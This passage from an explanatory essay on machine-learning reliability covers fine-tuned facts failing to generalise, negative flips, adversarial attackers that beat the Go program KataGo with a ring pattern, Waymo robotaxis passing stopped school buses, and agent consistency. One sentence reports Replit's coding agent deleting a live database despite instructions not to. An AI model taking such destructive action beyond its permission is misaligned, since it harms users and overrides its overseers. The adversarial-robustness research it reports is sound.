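Engineers can instead fine-tune the model on sentences that state the new fact and let training determine which weights change. This also tends to teach the fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with invented people. After ordinary fine-tuning on who each person's mother was, a model correctly answered only 1% of questions about who the mother's child was. With the original facts in its prompt, it answered all of them correctly. A likely reason for the failure is that training on "Y's mother is X"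 rewards the model for producing X after Y, but never for producing Y after X.

Models also struggle to combine facts learned this way. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that were almost entirely new to them. For example, they taught the models that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo.

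The models recalled 97% to almost 100% of the single facts but got only 5% to 18% of the chained questions right. A model that recalls each of two facts 99% of the time, and can combine them, should get about 98% right. The models got 77% to 98% right when they had to find something that two subjects had in common, such as a chemical linked to two diseases. In that case, the model has already memorised the answer for each disease.

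Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to where the network stores the new fact. A model combines facts mainly in its middle layers, but fine-tuning may put the new fact in early or late layers, which is enough for direct recall. In some cases, the fact spread to the middle layers as training continued, and the model then answered the chained question correctly. In others, it did not spread that far, because the loss is close to zero once the model recalls the fact, leaving almost no error for training to correct. By contrast, the modular-addition network kept changing after it had memorised its sums, partly because of the penalty on large weights.

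### Facts learned by rote that did generalise

Wu and colleagues got better results by splitting the training into two phases. In the first, a model with 1.5 billion weights memorised pairs of invented names, such as "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross", joined by a made-up symbol. Nothing in this phase showed that the symbol meant "mother". In the second, they fine-tuned the model on half of the pairs, rewritten as ordinary questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

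After one pass through this second set, the model correctly answered 76% of questions with new wording, averaged over five relations such as mother, author and capital. Training on ten wordings raised this to 91%. The model also did well in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was entirely in English. For facts about authors, a single pair and a single question were enough to reach about 75% on new wordings. More memorising in the first phase helped. In one comparison, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes through the pairs and 98% after ten.

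The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues' main tests changed only the wording of the question and required the same answer about the same person. The second phase taught the model that a familiar kind of question refers to a link it had already memorised. Dai and colleagues' chained questions instead require the model to find one answer internally and use it to look up another.

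Wu and colleagues also found smaller gains on similar tasks. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% to 26%, and only after the second phase included reversed questions about some of the pairs. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 14% to 36%. With both facts in the prompt, the model got 95% of the two-step questions right. As with edited facts, it reasoned much better from a fact in its prompt than from the same fact in its weights.

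### Replacing the whole model

A company can also train a new model on newer data, or retrain the old design. The new model may correctly answer questions about Messi's club and everything that follows from it. But it will also give different answers on cases unrelated to football, and some of these will be worse. Engineers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

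Suppose that accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on 10,000 cases, while 2% of the cases get worse.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new model has to correct 300 old mistakes to gain 100 right answers overall, because it also gets 200 previously correct answers wrong. Half of its 400 errors are therefore new, on inputs where people had no reason to expect them. A different model could also reach 96% by correcting 100 mistakes and introducing none. Greedy Soups was more accurate than ViT-3B on ImageNet, but it also got some images wrong that ViT-3B had classified correctly (negative flips).

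Models can differ in this way even when their designs and data are identical. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same networks several times, changing only the random choices made during training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set but differed more on blurred or pixelated photographs. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used for the training data.

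The researchers call this underspecification. Many settings of the weights fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and neither the data nor the test determines which one training will find. A company that replaces a model therefore has to test the new one under the conditions in which people will use it, and compare the two case by case.

### Moving a stored fact to where the model can use it

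If a fact is in the wrong layers, engineers might be able to repair the failure without retraining. Dai and colleagues tried this, and theirs is the most direct recent attempt to use an understanding of a network's internals to repair it. While a model worked on a chained question, they copied its internal numbers for the subject from one layer into another, which added no new information.

Copying the numbers for the relevant fact from early or late layers into the middle ones helped most. With the best pair of layers for each question, average accuracy on chained biomedical questions rose from 12.1% to 44.4%. Copying the numbers for an unrelated fact helped much less, so most of the gain came from using the relevant fact.

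Finding the best pair for a question requires knowing the right answer, so the search can help diagnose errors but isn't a practical way to fix them. The researchers therefore chose two pairs in advance for each model. One copied from about 80% of the way through the layers to the middle, and the other from about 10% of the way through. These pairs raised average accuracy to 35.7%, achieving nearly three-quarters of the possible gain.

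On the largest of the three Qwen models, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked almost as well as the copying, scoring 39.0% on the chained questions compared with 40.9%. On the smallest, it scored only 13.2%, compared with 34.9% for the copying. Step-by-step reasoning also made the Qwen models much worse at finding what two subjects had in common, while copying made them better.

Copying doesn't change the weights, so it has to be repeated every time the model runs. Even with copying, the six models got almost two-thirds of the chained questions wrong on average.

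## Superhuman Go programs and a weakness that retraining did not remove

When a network keeps making the same kind of mistake, engineers can retrain it on examples of that mistake and hope that it learns the general principle. The board game Go is a good test of this because the rules determine who has won, computers can play millions of games, and the best programs have been much stronger than any person for years.

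### Stones, captures and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. The player who occupies and surrounds more of the board at the end wins.

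A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, whatever they play. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties, and the other eye still protects the group. A group without two eyes can sometimes save itself by capturing enemy stones next to it, which often leads to a race to capture first. Suppose it is Black's turn, a black group has six liberties, the white group it is fighting has three, and they share none. Black can play elsewhere three times and still capture first, but a fourth move elsewhere loses the group.

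### How strong KataGo is

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. For any position, its network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself. During a game, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations before each move. The unit of search is the visit, which is roughly one position examined.

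Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is D points ahead should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo with 512 visits per move had a rating of about 4,500. The best human player at the time had 3,845, so KataGo should win about 98% of games against that player. The estimate is indirect, because it relies on comparisons with other programs, one of which had beaten four leading professionals 20–0.

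A program can't play this well from memory. KataGo had trained on about 2.9 billion positions, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so most positions in a game are new to it. Even without search, its network plays like a weak professional.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, purely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player never beats KataGo, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker started to win. They then gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

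The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The table shows the second attacker's results against the normal version of KataGo, with the attacker using 600 visits.

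| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Yet the attacker is a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked among beginners. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings rank all players on a single scale, so they can't represent this cycle. The 98% estimate therefore applies only to opponents who play ordinary Go.

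The attacker wins by building a small group and letting KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as in the race above, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

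People can use the same pattern. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the pattern to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

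### What the network had learned about living groups

A person who knows the rule of capture applies it to a ring as easily as to a line, because the rule doesn't depend on the group's shape. KataGo's network must have learned something else, which gives the right answer for nearly all the groups that occur in normal games. Its developer suggested that it had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. The network is convolutional, meaning that its layers mostly update each point on the board from the points around it. A local method might pass information about an eye from stone to stone. In a ring, that information could travel all the way round and be counted as a second eye.

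That mechanism is only an illustration, since Wang and colleagues did not work out the actual method. But they compared the network's internal numbers for a ring with those for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The numbers were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few groups differed sharply in the 26th. Retraining on ring positions later changed the same groups, so the misjudgement seems to be linked to the closed shape.

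Playing strength did not reveal the fault because it is an average. If p(o) is how often KataGo faces opponent o, and w(o) is its win rate against that opponent, then

average-case performance = Σ p(o) × w(o),

worst-case performance = the lowest w(o) for any opponent.

Suppose KataGo beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time, but one opponent in 10,000 knows the ring attack, and KataGo wins 3% of games against that opponent. This worst case lowers its average win rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Self-play wouldn't expose the fault either, because both sides misjudge rings in the same way and neither tries to capture one. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in about three years of use by enthusiasts and professionals.

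### Three attempts to remove the weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. For each, they measured how well an older attacker did against the defended network, then trained a new attacker against it.

| Defended network | Older attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | New attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
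|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% (original attacker) | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 3% (the attacker that beat the December network) | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent (attackers from earlier rounds) | 59% | 42% |
| Network of a different design | 2.5% (original attacker, with 512 visits for the network) | n/a | 78% |

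**Training on positions from the attack.** In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network of May 2023 won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without any search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo searching at 4,096 visits, again using the ring attack.

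The same thing happened with later networks. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, which cut KataGo's failure rate against it by well over a factor of ten. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of games against the May network by making KataGo form a larger, more oblong ring. The final stage of this attacker's training took less than 1% of the computing used to train the May network, or 9% including all the earlier stages.

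The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. The network's input lists the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. Further training on such positions cut the attacker's win rate to zero.

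**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** If each repair leaves room for a new attack, engineers might keep repairing the program until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds of this. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The attackers used the equivalent of about 5,100 days of computing on one graphics chip, compared with 280 for the defences.

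KataGo became good at beating all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All nine attackers used rings, with different stones inside them or in different places. A person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, but KataGo seemed to need separate training for each. The retrained network also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the undefended version. This resembles the negative flips that occur when a new model fails on cases the old one handled correctly.

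Two more attackers, trained without access to the networks from the earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds had therefore made successful attacks harder to find but had not eliminated them.

The Go programs known to have the weakness probably all use convolutional networks, so that design might be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 65,536 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

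The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it loses to amateurs. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also built a ring position on a small 11-by-11 board that the transformer misjudged, so the full board's size can't be the only difficulty. As the transformer became stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a convolutional network trained for comparison. Both seem to have picked up the faulty method while learning to play well.

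Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Self-play training is a more likely cause, but the experiment included no network trained another way, and a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues cite separate work in which a network combining convolution with a transformer resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it remained vulnerable.

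### Does the weakness matter?

These ring positions hardly ever occur in normal play, so the weakness rarely affects someone who uses KataGo to study their own games. But how often they occur depends on the opponent, and once Pelrine knew the pattern, he could produce it in nearly every game. An average measured on ordinary games is therefore a good guide to how well a program will perform only when nobody is looking for its failures.

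More search helps because the search program applies the exact rules of capture. It has to examine the right moves first, though, and the network influences which ones it examines. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

(average estimate so far) + α × (network's probability for the move) × √N / (1 + n),

where n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number to all the moves from that position, and α is a constant. A move that the network considers unlikely gets few visits at first. The second term grows for neglected moves as N increases, so with unlimited search the program would find every capture.

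In practice, the amount of search needed can be enormous. Wang and colleagues took ten positions that KataGo could still have won, from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. In five such positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits. An attacker trained against more search sets its traps further ahead, which offsets part of the benefit of the extra search.

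People have blind spots too, so Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer test than perfection. An observer who knows where the program will go wrong lets a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what happens next, choose those moves instead. If the person reliably does much better, the program has failed in a way that people would not. Every defended network failed this test, because an amateur can almost always find the right reply to these attacks.

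The comparison favours people in one respect, because nobody can search for a professional's weaknesses by playing a million games against a frozen copy of them. We don't know what such a search would find. A person who loses to a ring of stones can also be careful in the next game, while KataGo's weights stay fixed until its developer retrains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while attackers are still learning to exploit it. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents and finding attacks more efficiently, so that training can cover many more of them.

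These results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. The developer began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but the researchers did not test them. It is an open question whether those networks, or the ones KataGo has used in 2025 and 2026, still have the weakness. Wins against the old attackers would not show that it is gone, because the networks of 2023 and 2024 also beat the attackers they had trained against and then lost to new ones.

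## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A robotaxi comes across rare cases in ordinary traffic, without the specially trained opponent that researchers needed to find KataGo's weakness. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025, people noticed some of them driving past school buses that had stopped for children.

The robotaxis broke the rule that drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and must stay stopped. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's engineers knew this rule and wanted the cars to obey it every time, so the case shows how hard it can be to make a system follow a rule reliably, even when nobody disputes the right answer.

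### The first reports and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 in its *ODI Resume* (2025). A Waymo car came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the students, and down the other side, past the stop arm. In a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

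A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses film drivers who pass illegally. On 20 November, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo that its robotaxis had illegally passed the district's stopped school buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. However, Waymo installed the update gradually from 5 to 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

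The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported, but announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company pointed out that the problem had caused no injuries. The recall was largely a formality, since Waymo's filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows that all 3,067 vehicles covered already had the new software.

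### The cause that Waymo identified

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to the recall report, the failure happened in four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. Because of that prediction, it sometimes registered the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
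4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its signals on.

The feature already existed, but it started to cause this failure only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. The release therefore introduced a negative flip. The corrected version prioritises staying still for a school bus over making way for other vehicles.

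The case is only indirect evidence about neural networks, because Waymo's system combines them with sensors, maps, hand-written software and remote staff. Engineers often train a network to predict what other road users will do, but the recall report does not identify which parts of Waymo's system are learned. The public documents therefore do not show how much the learned parts contributed to the failures.

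The main remedy looks more like ordinary programming than retraining, since it sets which of two instructions takes priority. Such a change applies to every stopped school bus at once, without thousands of new training examples. But it works only if the rest of the system recognises that the vehicle ahead is a school bus and that its signals are on.

Waymo's explanation may also cover only some of the violations. The company linked 12 citations (notices of a fine) to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district had counted 19 violations since August, and the faulty release was not in wide use until about a month after that count began. Some of the other seven may have had a different cause, although the police may not have sent every citation by then.

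### Violations after the update

The violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta as of 5 December. The Austin school district issued its 20th citation after Waymo announced that it had fixed the fault. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing Austin's total to 24.

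School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* also gives 24 for mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23 for the incidents that led to a second federal investigation on 23 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which opened that investigation, looks into accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers.

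Waymo told FOX 7 that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are too small to confirm this. The count rose by five in the eight weeks after the district's letter, but the schools were closed for part of that time. If the buses ran in five or six of those weeks, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. Even with no improvement, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer.

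The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. On a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past two extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

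The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB's preliminary report, which leaves the probable cause open. The human assistant was clearly wrong, but the software also needed help, in good light, with signals that a person at the scene could hardly miss.

Asking a person is a sensible way to deal with rare cases, but it adds that person's mistakes to the system. Suppose the software asks about one stopped bus in 100, and the assistants get one answer in 100 wrong. The car will then get a wrong answer at one bus in 10,000, and improving the rest of the software can't bring the failure rate below that.

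Waymo also gathered more examples of the difficult case. It told FOX 7 that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and School Bus Fleet reported in March on joint tests with school buses to study the lighting of their stop arms. Neither report gives results, so it is unclear what the data changed in the software.

### The recall query of November 2026

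On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That article still gives 19 violations for Austin, the same number as in the district's letter from a year earlier.

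NHTSA's statement shows that the cars still sometimes broke the rule after the update, but the update may still have made violations less frequent. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, and the period after the update may be much longer than the period before it. If there were 20 incidents in the ten weeks before the update and 21 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate fell by almost two-thirds.

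Waymo's reply also doesn't contradict NHTSA, since most of the later incidents could have happened before the end of March. If there were no violations after that, the improvement is large. Austin's schools were probably open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the autumn 2025 rate, there would have been about 30 violations in that time. But the claim is Waymo's own, and a violation does not always lead to a citation. The first incident that Waymo linked to the software fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one.

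### People who pass the same buses

Waymo's cars account for very few of the illegal passes in Austin. By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations for the school year, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. On 12 January, only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus was Waymo's.

We can't tell from these counts whether Waymo's cars are more careful than other drivers, because the public documents don't include how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo's cars were worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.3% of the traffic around school buses, and better if they made up more.

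Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive another. He presumably meant that people learn from one fine and Waymo's cars had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most drivers would not be caught twice in a few months even if they learned nothing. Waymo's software also drives a whole fleet, so it encounters far more buses than any one person does. Sharing software should be an advantage, though, since one successful correction reaches every car within days.

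### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco area. Waymo publishes their crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
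| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Compared with human drivers, that is about 1.3 nines for serious crashes and three-quarters of a nine for the other two types. In its September 2026 announcement, Waymo said the middle row amounted to 841 fewer crashes with injuries.

Waymo computed these figures itself by comparing the crash reports it must send to NHTSA with police records of human crashes. It left out freeways, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. The last adjustment helps Waymo, but it is too small to explain a more than fivefold difference. According to Quartz (2026), the research has passed peer review, but analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads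 that Waymo has mapped in advance.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% doesn't contradict the 82%, because the two sets of figures cover different kinds of crash. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show an 84% reduction in injury crashes there, slightly better than its average.

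The improvement varies with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 at the human rate, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Other drivers may have caused many of the rear-end crashes, which better software in the car ahead can do little to prevent.

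None of the school-bus violations led to a crash, so they don't affect these figures. A car can be much safer than a human driver by this measure and still break a traffic rule that every learner driver knows.

Other unusual situations have caused trouble. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes two further recalls in late 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes in October and November. Waymo avoided this rare case by stopping all freeway trips until its cars can handle such closures.

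The other recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports a related problem that Austin police had raised about six months earlier, after officers saw the cars disregard their directions when the traffic light was green.

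### How many miles without a failure are enough

A rare failure is hard to remove, and it is also hard to prove that it has gone. Suppose that a car has a certain kind of crash at an average rate of λ per mile, and that each crash is independent of the others. The probability of driving m miles without one is

e^(−λm).

If this probability is below 5%, a clean record over m miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than λ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives

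m = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

To rule out one crash per million miles, a car needs about three million miles without a crash.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free miles needed | Compared with Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 serious crashes per million miles (the human rate) | 14 million | 5% |
| A tenth of that | 143 million | 53% |
| A hundredth of that | 1.4 billion | 5.3 times |
| One death per 100 million miles (roughly the US average) | 300 million | 1.1 times |

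Each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles to prove. The formula also shows which of Waymo's results are solid. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, since it had none in either city. In Los Angeles its cars drove 67 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta its cars drove 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes there, and about a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta result proves very little on its own.

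Waymo had about three serious crashes across all five cities, so the formula for a clean record does not apply, and its 3 must be replaced with 7.75. The data therefore rule out any rate above 7.75 / 271.3, or 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, which is 86% below the human rate. The best estimate is a 95% reduction, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to prove a full nine, meaning a 90% reduction.

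For school buses, it is more useful to measure failures per stopped bus than per mile, since most miles involve no stopped bus. Waymo would need about 3,000 correct stops in a row to show that its cars fail at fewer than one bus in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that they fail at fewer than one in 10,000. The same formula works for weeks. If Austin had 20 school weeks without a violation, the true rate is probably below 3 / 20, or 0.15 a week. That is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025, so Waymo's cars would have gained one nine on this task, assuming that no violations went uncited.

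Some harms are too rare to measure this way. NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 show that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death per 830 billion miles. Showing that Waymo's rate is lower would take about 2.5 trillion miles without a death, or over 9,000 times the distance its cars have driven. Regulators therefore can't wait for enough crash data and have to judge the cars by violations, which are far more common.

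All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but its software changes often. Waymo began replacing its August 2025 release after 11 weeks. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have needed well over a year to drive the 143 million miles in the table. Miles driven with older software are still some evidence of how safe a new release is, because most of the system carries over. But an update can introduce a failure that the earlier miles did not reveal, as the August release did.

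### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the artificial intelligence team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, called this kind of progress a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that every further nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

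This seems to conflict with the power law from the section on image recognition, in which each nine multiplies the data needed by

M = 10^(1/β).

β sets how fast error falls as the data grows. With β = 0.5, M is 100, so each nine requires 100 times as many additional examples as the nine before it.

The two claims agree if data collection grows fast enough. If the total amount of data grows by a factor of g every year, then

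years per nine = log M / log g,

which is the same for every nine. Waymo's total passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and reached 271 million by the end of June 2026, so g was about 2.7. If every mile counted as one example and that growth continued, each nine would take 4.6 years with β = 0.5 and 9.2 years with β = 0.25.

But if the fleet's annual mileage stayed at about 171 million, a hundredfold increase from today's total would take almost 160 years, and the next nine would take 100 times as long. So the work for each nine stays constant only if each year's work brings in far more data than the last, either because the fleet is larger or because computers do more of the sorting and labelling.

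These are illustrations, not forecasts, because miles are a poor measure of what the system learns. Most miles are uneventful, and engineers can search the recordings for unusual situations, simulate others, or write a rule. Nobody outside Waymo knows what β would be for its cars, or whether their error follows a power law at all. Karpathy's rule is one engineer's impression, from a company that took a different approach to self-driving.

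A hand-written rule can avoid the power law. If Waymo's change of priorities had been enough, a few weeks of programming would have gained several nines on stopped school buses, with hardly any new data. It wasn't enough because the cars also had to recognise the signals, and in January the remote assistant had to read them correctly too. The work needed for each nine can therefore stay the same for long stretches and still be unpredictable, because engineers don't know in advance how many separate causes one kind of failure has.

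Proving each additional nine of reliability on the road still takes ten times as many failure-free miles as the one before, no matter how engineers achieved it. At Waymo's recent growth rate, the fleet's total mileage increases tenfold in about 2.3 years.

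## Language-model agents given the same task several times

A language-model agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail exactly the same task on the next. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for instance by searching the web, running programs or changing a booking. The model writes a command, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

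Errors can do more harm when a program acts on its answers. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues mention this case and argue that an average success rate gives too little information about when an agent will fail.

### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first has a 90% chance of completing any given task each time it tries. The second always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish them.

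Two other measures can. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs of a task, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If an agent completes a task with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

pass^k = p^k,

and the score on a whole test is the average over its tasks.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task nine times in ten | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
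| Always completes the same nine tasks in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent makes random mistakes, so running it again often helps if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. The second agent lacks something it needs for the tenth task, so running it again doesn't help, but its owner can identify that task and give it to a person.

### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

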